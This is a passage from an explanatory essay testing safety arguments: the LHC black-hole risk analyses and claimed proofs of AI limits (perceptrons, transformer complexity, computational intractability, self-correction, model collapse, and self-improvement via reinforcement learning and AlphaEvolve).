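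| Situation | P(harm, if sound) | P(flawed) | P(harm, if flawed) | P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Same argument, much lower estimate | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Second, independent argument added | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ (both flawed) | 10⁻³ | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The estimate in the second row is plausible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Lowering the estimate that far barely changes the total risk, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument. Adding a second argument reduces the risk about 500-fold, provided the two arguments don't share a flaw.

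Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for giving several arguments. The argument from white dwarfs would hold even if Hawking's theory were wrong and black holes did not evaporate. A long chain of reasoning is less reliable, because any step may contain an error. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz needed about 30 steps to reach a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year for strangelets at RHIC. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chain would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong.

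Nobody knows how likely CERN's safety argument for the LHC is to be flawed, or how likely a disaster would be if it were. Ord and colleagues suggested that, out of 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's, one might contain a serious error. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overconfident to assume so low a figure without an argument for it, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as the final assessment of the risk.

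Everything depends on this last probability, which should arguably be very small. A mistake in a safety argument does not create a danger. Jaffe and colleagues had similarly said that loopholes in the evidence on strangelets would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. The flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found did not reveal a danger.

Another flaw was even less important. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, found that Giddings and Mangano's method understates how many black holes the Earth would trap. In their example, it would miss 30 to 50 per cent of them. This does not affect the safety of the LHC, because Giddings and Mangano had already assumed that the Earth would trap some.

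A black hole could destroy the Earth only if several well-tested theories failed in a particular way and the evidence from white dwarfs was also wrong. Castle Bravo shows that an omitted process can be harmful, but the lithium-7 reaction required no failure of known physics. A probability far below 0.15 per cent therefore seems reasonable for the LHC. Even so, the formula shows that how safe people should consider the machine depends on this judgement, not on a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰.

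Some critics objected that the reasoning of Ord and colleagues would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answered that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out.

### Larger colliders

The LHC has run for years without incident. Actu Alt Plus' *10 millions de milliards de collisions au LHC* (2026) reports that physicists found no microscopic black holes in collisions recorded by one of the LHC's detectors from 2016 to 2018. It says they ruled out the production of such black holes up to 11.4 TeV, or 88 per cent of the available energy. This result covers only energies the LHC has reached, so on its own it would be a poor reason to consider a more powerful collider safe.

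The LHC shut down in June 2026 for a major upgrade (Banks, 2026, *CERN says Large Hadron Collider has 'exceeded every expectation'*). The upgrade is meant to raise the collision rate about sevenfold. The cosmic-ray argument still holds by a wide margin, because cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the original LHC programmes.

A large increase in energy would be a bigger change. CERN is studying a Future Circular Collider that could eventually reach 100 TeV. By the formula above, a cosmic-ray proton would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ electron volts to match it, which is some 50 times the figure for the LHC but still well within the observed range. An iron nucleus would need about 3 × 10²⁰ electron volts, three times the energy that Ellis and colleagues give for the most energetic cosmic rays. The evidence for the safety of a 100 TeV machine therefore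 depends much more on what the most energetic cosmic rays are made of. Giddings and Mangano noted signs of many heavy nuclei below about 5 × 10¹⁹ electron volts, but also signs that protons make up a significant share at around that energy, which is ten times what a proton would need to match the collider.

Sokolov and Pshirkov examined this collider and warned that it "differs significantly" from the LHC. White dwarfs would no longer stop every neutral black hole at these energies, although neutron stars would stop practically all of them. Sokolov and Pshirkov calculated that in the worst case a trapped black hole would need at least 100,000 years to consume the Earth. In their abstract, they claim to exclude only those stable black holes that are charged.

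More recent planning documents deal with other hazards. The second volume of the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) sets out a safety concept focused on protecting people on and near the site. It mainly covers the first stage, which would collide electrons with their antiparticles at much lower energies than the LHC. The planners intend to adapt it for the later proton collider when they design that machine's infrastructure.

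A recent survey shows how far some physicists extend the argument from nature's record. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 experts about vacuum decay and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents put the chance that our vacuum could decay at 45.6 per cent. When asked to assume that it could, 11 of the 20 put the chance that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could trigger the decay at zero. Stone and colleagues stressed that the results have no bearing on any existing or planned collider. Some physicists had declined to take part because they feared the press would suggest otherwise.

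Four of those who answered zero reasoned that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, it would have happened already. Some cited the extreme heat of the early universe, which is a sound reason as far as that heat matches what a machine could produce. Others made the much stronger claim that every experiment people could ever conduct has probably already happened naturally. The history of uranium counts against this, since no ore contains pure uranium-235. Five respondents gave probabilities of 90 to 100 per cent because they thought a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. This is just as hard to establish, because a physically possible process can still require more energy or material than anyone could ever assemble.

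## Proofs of what neural networks cannot compute

The evidence about colliders came from observation, and a new observation could in principle overturn it. Several well-known claims about the limits of artificial intelligence rest on mathematical proofs instead. A proof covers only machines that satisfy its premises, and engineers keep redesigning their machines, so these limits may be less permanent than they look. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) includes a table of such results, in which the entry on whether people can interrupt an AI system has the note "only under limited assumptions". The other results have assumptions too, even where the table has no such note.

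Many of these proofs concern neural networks, which are programs made of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good outputs for a set of examples.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced an early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Its input is a picture made of points that are either on or off. Each detector in the first layer produces a yes or no based on the points it is connected to. A single output unit then computes a weighted sum of these results and produces a yes if the sum is above a threshold.

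Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied how much of the picture a single detector has to cover. They began to classify geometrical patterns by the type of computation that recognizes them in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), and set out the full theory in *Perceptrons* (1969). They defined the *order* of a perceptron as the largest number of points that any one of its detectors depends on. The order of a task is the lowest order of any perceptron that can do it, with any number of detectors and any weights.

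The best-known result in *Perceptrons* is about parity, or whether the number of points that are on is odd. For a picture of *n* points, parity has order *n*, meaning that at least one detector must see the entire picture.

The proof uses the fact that parity depends only on how many points are on, not where they are. Suppose a perceptron of order *k* computes parity. If we average its total over every rearrangement of the points, the average still falls on the correct side of the threshold, and it depends only on *m*, the number of points that are on. Minsky and Papert showed that this average is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. It must be below the threshold when *m* is 0, above it when *m* is 1, below it when *m* is 2, and so on up to *n*, so it crosses the threshold *n* times. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross the threshold at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

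With three points, for example, the total has to cross the threshold three times. Detectors that each see two points can produce only a parabola, which crosses it at most twice. With 1,000 points, some detector needs 1,000 connections. This was a setback for anyone who hoped to recognize patterns with many simple detectors that each look at a small area. Minsky and Papert proved a similar result for telling whether a figure is all in one piece, where the number of connections some detector needs grows with the size of the picture.

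### The conjecture about more layers

These proofs assume a single layer of detectors, each with a limited view, and one output unit. Liu explains in a guide to the book that its mathematics is a theory of two-layered perceptrons and includes no empirical results. Near the end, Minsky and Papert turned to networks with more layers, about which they had proved little. They gave their intuitive opinion that "the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. In a 1971 report to funding agencies, they admitted that "virtually nothing" was known about what one such machine could compute, but they believed it could do little more than a perceptron of low order.

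Minsky and Papert knew that a large enough network can compute parity. For example, it can have *n* units between the input and the output, each connected to every point. The first unit switches on if at least one point is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts these signals, starting by adding the first. If *m* points are on, the first *m* units switch on, and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − …, which equals 1 when *m* is odd and 0 when it is even.

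In 1969, nobody had a good way to train the units in the middle. Rosenblatt's training method adjusted only the weights of the output unit. In 1986, David Rumelhart and his colleagues trained networks to compute parity using backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each weight in every layer would affect the error. They wrote that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about learning in multilayer machines "was misplaced".

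Their success was consistent with the parity theorem because the middle units took input from every point, as the theorem requires. Engineers could also keep the detectors small by adding layers. One group of units can compute the parity of two points, another can combine two such results, and so on. For 1,024 points this takes ten rounds of pairing, and no unit needs more than a few inputs.

In a later interview for Web of Stories, Minsky still complained of a "false rumor" that researchers had escaped the limitations. He said it had kept anyone from making further progress in understanding the limits of many-layered networks without loops. He was right that the theorem still held, but the reason to expect little from multilayer networks had always been the conjecture, not the theorem.

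Minsky and Papert made another conjecture when they reissued the book in 1988. They predicted that networks trained by gradually adjusting their weights would fail to scale up, because training would get stuck, converge too slowly or need extremely large weights. In 2012 a network trained this way, with about 60 million weights, far outperformed its rivals at classifying photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. Developers still use this method to train today's language models, which are much larger.

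The book's influence on funding is harder to judge. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university course notes, says the theorems are correct but the wider community's interpretation of them led researchers to almost completely abandon neural networks for over a decade. Papert made fun of such accounts in 1988 in *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), retelling the story as a version of Snow White with himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill one of two sister sciences. Minsky and Papert thought the research had declined because nobody could find a better learning method. Both explanations are compatible with researchers having mistakenly treated a proof about one layer of small detectors as a reason to give up on all other neural networks.

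Although nobody was using the perceptron theorem to dismiss a danger, it still works as a test of Sandberg's conditions because the limitation depended on a design that any engineer could change.

### Transformers that answer in one pass

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them in parallel through a fixed number of layers, however long the text is, and then produces one more token.

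William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out what this design implies in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) by comparing transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, which switch on when at least a certain number of their inputs are on. The *depth* of a circuit is the number of gates a signal passes through in sequence. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length.

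Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that a transformer's numbers have limited precision, with about as many digits as it takes to write down the length of the text. They proved that a few layers of threshold gates can then compute whatever one transformer layer computes. Since the transformer has a fixed number of layers, the whole circuit has a fixed depth, so anything the transformer can compute in one pass is in TC⁰.

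The earlier result assumed limited precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice, so engineers cannot overcome the limitation just by increasing the model's numerical precision.

Parity is in TC⁰, because the arrangement that adds and subtracts "at least one", "at least two" and so on is a two-layer threshold circuit. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a transformer that computes parity in one pass. Transformers still learn parity badly, partly because flipping any single bit changes the answer, and they often fail on strings longer than those they trained on.

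There is a much easier method, which is to keep a running total. Take the string 101101:

| Next bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total (1 = odd so far, 0 = even so far) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At each step, the model needs only the previous total and the next bit. It writes the new total as a token, which becomes part of the text it reads on the next pass. This intermediate text is called a *chain of thought*. The final total is 0, so the string contains an even number of ones.

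The same procedure solves problems that a transformer probably cannot solve in one pass. Suppose a text describes 1,000 swaps among five cups, and the question is where each cup ends up. The model has to keep track of 120 possible orders instead of two possibilities, but each step is still easy if it writes down the order after every swap. Without writing anything down, a transformer could solve this for every number of swaps only if the class TC⁰ contained the class NC¹, which complexity theorists consider unlikely.

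In a later paper on chains of thought, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends on how many steps the model may write. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the model can do little more than before. If it grows in proportion to the length, a slightly modified transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a class called P, discussed below.

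The premise that the amount of step-by-step computation stays fixed as the question gets longer no longer holds. Each pass is still in TC⁰, and the weights and precision can stay the same, but a model that writes 1,000 tokens makes 1,000 passes, each of which can use the results of the earlier ones. This change required no new hardware. People first asked models to show their working, and developers later trained models to do this at length.

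These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some choice of weights, and training may not find those weights. They also concern inputs of unlimited length. For any fixed length, a big enough network could store every answer. Someone has to test a particular model to find out how far it gets.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published such a test in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave four puzzles to *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. Each puzzle becomes harder as a number *N* increases, while the rules stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *N* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river in a small boat, and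 rearranging stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared pairs of related models with and without long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The reasoning models reached that point at a higher difficulty, but Shojaee and colleagues concluded that they "ultimately encounter the same fundamental limitations" as the ordinary models. They also observed that as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones.

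The best-known reply is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Its human author, Alex Lawsen, thanks the AI model Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing". He later explained that the paper had started as a joke, but some of its objections are good.

The models had to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. At roughly ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks would take more than 300,000 tokens, several times as many as the models could produce, so their failures at that size are not evidence about reasoning. But the solution for 10 disks would take only about 10,000 tokens, and accuracy had already collapsed by that size. The length limit therefore can't explain where the collapse began, unless the models gave up early because they predicted that they would run out of tokens.

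Another objection is that some of the river crossings have no solution. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can never get across under the puzzle's rules. The test counted it as an error when models failed to solve these cases.

The reply also reports that models could write a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The program is only a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, so a model could have memorized it, which weakens the evidence. The result is still relevant to what the models can accomplish, since a person who needed to move a 15-disk tower would accept the program's output. It also fits the reply's point that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi solution is long but repetitive, whereas a river crossing can take only 11 moves and still require a search.

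Other researchers reran two of the puzzles the following month. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable ones, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when allowed to solve it in stages. The collapse on river crossings was therefore largely a result of including unsolvable puzzles, while the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi probably reflected a real limitation of the 2025 models.

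Even a real collapse would not establish a fundamental limitation, because it shows only where accuracy reached zero for certain models working without tools. In Shojaee and colleagues' own comparison, more reasoning moved that point. Fermi also had a pile of graphite and uranium in which the reaction died out, but he had measured the quantity that determined the outcome and could tell how to raise it, which is information a score of zero does not give.

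Results from 2026 make it hard to believe that reasoning models cannot sustain long, complex arguments. An internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains that a fluid that starts smooth and at rest can develop a singularity in a finite time. According to Scientific American, the equations then give an infinite speed at some points, which cannot happen in nature. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Another OpenAI model took 17 hours to produce and check that version. In the same year, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The repository *Erdos90*, by plby, contains a Lean proof of the counterexample.

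Lean rejects an argument if a single step is wrong, so these proofs are long chains of reasoning without a mistake. The models were newer than those in the Apple tests, and working with a proof checker let them discard a faulty step and try again, whereas the earlier models had to write a complete list of moves unaided. The proofs show that failure to write out 32,767 moves from memory was a poor guide to what reasoning models would be able to do a year later, though they don't show that a model of 2026 could complete that task.

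### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

Arguments from computational hardness go further, because they are supposed to cover every method, including ones not yet invented. Complexity theorists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*. If *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists think no such method exists, but whether P equals NP is still an open question.

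Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argued that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable in this sense. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about which behaviours people display in which situations, and who may use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program, no longer than some given limit, that behaves at least slightly like a person. In each situation *s*, some set of behaviours *B_s* out of all possible behaviours *B* counts as human-like. The program *A* must satisfy:

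probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in a set, so the fraction is the success rate of random choice. If 2 behaviours out of 100 are human-like, the program has to do noticeably better than 2 per cent. The extra amount ε may shrink as situations become more complex, but only slowly. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

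Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this is intractable by linking it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, the task is to tell from samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1 whether a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable under standard assumptions.

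Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on new samples. The labels would be predictable if the program beat a coin toss, and unpredictable if it never did after many tries. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so the learning method cannot exist.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They called systems that seem human-like "decoys" that more rigorous tests will expose. They added that engineers cannot get around the result by building one ability at a time, because assembling the parts would then have to be intractable.

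*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the step that links the two problems. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on data about human behaviour. The proof applies it to data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern a computer can generate efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on those other patterns without contradiction. The proof does show that no method can learn *every* such pattern efficiently, but researchers have known something like this since the 1980s.

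Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by applying the argument to image labelling. The mathematics is not specific to people, so replacing "human-like behaviour" with "correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet" would prove in the same way that no computer can feasibly learn to label them. Computers have been learning to do this since 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

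Van Rooij and colleagues called their result a lower limit on the real difficulty because Dr. Ingenia's data are much better than any real engineer's. Guerzhoy answers that they made her task easier in some ways but may have made it harder by requiring her method to cope with arbitrary data, in which case the result is not a lower limit. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour, rather than arbitrary data, is hard to learn. They would also have to account for *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Networks designed for images, for example, learn natural images easily because their structure suits that kind of data.

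A defender might reply that people can follow any algorithm, so human behaviour includes patterns as hard as any in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy points out that people usually need pen and paper to do this. If the data include the steps they write down, the pattern may be much easier to learn. Including intermediate steps also helped transformers with the five cups. If the data omit the steps, the problem becomes unnatural, like predicting a coded message without ever seeing the key.

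Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-level AI is possible, but the gap leaves very little of the original conclusion. The standard in the theorem is also so low that existing systems appear to meet it, since language models predict what people write far better than chance. No finite test can contradict a theorem about situations of unlimited complexity, but if the proof applied to human behaviour, it would be surprising for that behaviour to be so predictable in the cases people have tried. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that these tests are not critical enough, and they could give that answer however well a system did.

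Van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim in a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. Their university, Radboud, publicized the article.

If someone repaired the proof, it would rule out machines that closely imitate people, which would give psychologists a reason not to treat AI systems as models of the mind. But it would not rule out dangerous machines, which don't have to resemble people, so as an argument for safety it would fail Sandberg's relevance condition.

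### Hard problems and powerful machines

Other writers have argued directly that computational hardness will keep AI weak. As Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. It therefore gains only slightly more than they do, and its advantage has little long-term effect. Gwern is responding in part to the writer Ramez Naam, who was mainly concerned with whether AI systems could design better ones, but the argument would apply to any task. It requires every step to be true, and Gwern disputes nearly all of them.

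The claim that important tasks are NP-hard usually refers to finding an exact, optimal answer in the worst case, which people rarely need to do. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, yet mathematicians have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, they have found a route within 0.05 per cent of the shortest. Go is also extremely hard in theory, but programs play it far better than any person.

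The theory also leaves out constant factors. Two agents can face the same steep rise in difficulty while one is a million times faster, and the theory applies to people as much as to machines. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who writes that robots would not need to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly to defeat humanity, because "they'd merely need to be smarter than us", with better imperfect methods than evolution gave people.

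Small advantages can also add up. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that the program Komodo would have won about 94 per cent of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Its chance of winning a five-game match rises to about 99.8 per cent.

Some problems do seem to resist all this. Cryptographers choose problems they believe are hard in nearly every case, although nobody has proved it, and an almost correct key is useless. These problems may limit a superhuman machine as much as they limit anyone. But a machine doesn't have to break the code to read a message. As Gwern notes, the documents Edward Snowden leaked showed that the US National Security Agency steals keys, intercepts computers in the mail and plants weaknesses in software.

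Gwern's essay refutes the general argument that computational complexity makes powerful AI impossible, but it does not establish how powerful AI will be. If solving a task exactly is NP-hard, that is still some evidence that the task is difficult. To show that this limits what AI can do, someone would have to prove that approximate solutions are also hard to find in the cases that arise in practice, and that nothing else would serve the purpose.

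### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Gwern also mentioned that a hardness result might depend on a conjecture that turns out to be false. This happened in October 2026 to one of the most widely used conjectures in the field, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether a set of on/off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the switches is in its named position. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number.

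In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, summarizes it as the claim that the time needed to solve such problems in the worst case is exponential. Some methods were faster than trying every setting, but under the hypothesis each added switch would multiply the work by some fixed factor whatever the method. Good researchers had tried hard for decades to find something better and failed. This was the main evidence for the hypothesis and a fairly severe test of it, but it was not a proof.

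On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Aaronson says the new method takes time that grows roughly as exp(n/√log n), slightly slower than exponential growth. OpenAI checked the result in Lean. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that the company asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand the proof and present it to the public, and that he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. Impagliazzo called the first version he saw completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one. Two days after the announcement, Lance Fortnow published the post "The Exponential Time Refutation" on *Computational Complexity*, his blog with Gasarch.

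Many theorems have the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, then this problem takes at least a certain amount of time". These theorems are still valid, but the hypothesis is false, so they no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard, though the problems may be hard anyway. P versus NP also remains open. If P equalled NP, a computer could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time and the hypothesis would be false. But the failure of the hypothesis does not show that P equals NP, because the new method for 3-SAT is still far slower than polynomial.

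The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues does not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the hypothesis's refutation does not change the theorem's standing after Guerzhoy's criticism. The refutation does weaken their description of the required resources as "astronomical", because NP-hardness by itself suggests only that no polynomial-time method exists, and the hypothesis was the usual reason for expecting exponential growth.

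The algorithm has not yet changed how anyone solves 3-SAT problems in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Practical programs use quite different methods, and Gwern cites one that had already solved a planning problem with nearly 20 million variables in under 15 seconds.

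## The claim that AI cannot improve itself

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Several of the most serious fears about AI involve some version of it, so it would matter a great deal if AI could not improve itself.

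"AI cannot improve itself" can mean that a model cannot correct its own answers, that it cannot learn from its own output, or that it cannot do the research that produces better models. These three claims rest on different experiments, and a model could fail at one of these tasks while succeeding at another.

### Correcting its own answers

In October 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model a question, told it to look for problems in its answer, and asked it to answer again, giving it no other help. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 per cent after one review and to 89 per cent after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent.

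Earlier papers had reported that self-correction worked. Huang and colleagues found that some of those researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent, because the model could not change an answer that was already right.

Some simple arithmetic explains why unaided review does harm. Suppose a model gets a fraction *a* of its answers right. A review turns a fraction *x* of the right answers into wrong ones and a fraction *y* of the wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy rises only if:

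(1 − a) × y > a × x

At 95.5 per cent accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones by about 21 to 1. The review therefore improves accuracy only if the model is more than about 21 times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. The required ratio rises with the model's initial accuracy.

The limitation was demonstrated in models from 2023, which researchers had prompted but not trained to review their work. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model by rewarding it for improving between its first and second attempts, as they describe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Before this training, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent on the second attempt. Afterwards it rose from 60.0 to 64.4 per cent. The improvement is modest, but the model made it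 without outside feedback on its answers, which the models of 2023 could not do.

Developers can also give a model outside feedback. A model that writes a program can run it and read the error message, and a model that writes a proof can submit it to a checker such as Lean. "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" (Huang et al., 2023) is about models working without such feedback, so its result doesn't show that these methods fail. The "Yet" in the title also limits the claim to the models of the time.

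### Learning from its own output

The best-known evidence for the second claim is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The output got steadily worse. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

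Rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words a model writes. A sample of 1,000 words has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A model that learns only from a sample without the word will never write it, and neither will any model trained on its output. Each generation loses a little more variety, and nothing in the process restores it.

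This was a sound result about models whose developers throw away the original data. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found that the decline was much smaller when they kept 10 per cent of it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues took up the point the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They compared replacing the old data in each round with adding the new data to it. In a simple statistical model, where *E* is the error after the first round:

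error after n rounds, replacing the data = n × E

error after n rounds, adding to the data ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) × E ≈ 1.64 × E

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times as large in the first case and at most 1.64 times as large in the second. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories, and other models on molecules and images. Performance declined when they replaced the data but not when they accumulated it. The drawback of accumulation is that the data set grows in every round, but developers have no reason to delete the text they already own.

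Keeping the old data prevents a decline but does not make a model better. For that, something has to separate good output from bad. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far this can go in January 2025, when it described the training of its reasoning model R1. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples to imitate. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and a simple program compared the final results with the known solution or ran the code against tests. The training signal for each answer was:

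signal = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The right answers get a signal of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the kind of reasoning used in the right answers more likely. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. When the model answered each question 64 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7 per cent.

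If all 16 answers are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method can therefore make a model reliable only if it already gets some answers right. An experimenter who tried the method on a weaker model, or on harder questions, might have concluded that it did not work.

Yang Yue and colleagues raised a serious objection later in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Given enough attempts at each problem, the original models solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training had made the models better at finding solutions already within their reach. If so, there is a limit to what the method can teach. But it still makes occasional successes dependable, and unreliability is the main reason people give for thinking that AI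 cannot improve itself.

A defender of the second claim could also reply that people supplied the answers, so R1-Zero did not really improve by itself. This may be true, but the claim then fails Sandberg's relevance condition, because developers can supply as many answers as they like and the limitation does not make anyone safer.

Models can now also improve through practice on a task. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou describes a test in which models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially from one game to the next.

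### Searching for better programs

In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve computer programs. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. The language models propose changes, the scoring program runs each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. The system can work even if most proposals are useless, because it discards them.

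AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. It found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. It also made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this was a small but literal case of an AI system improving the process that produces it.

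People still chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs. The method works only where a computer can score an attempt quickly and the score measures what people want. It can be used to make a calculation faster, but not to judge whether a research question is worth asking.

### Does unreliability make the process run down?

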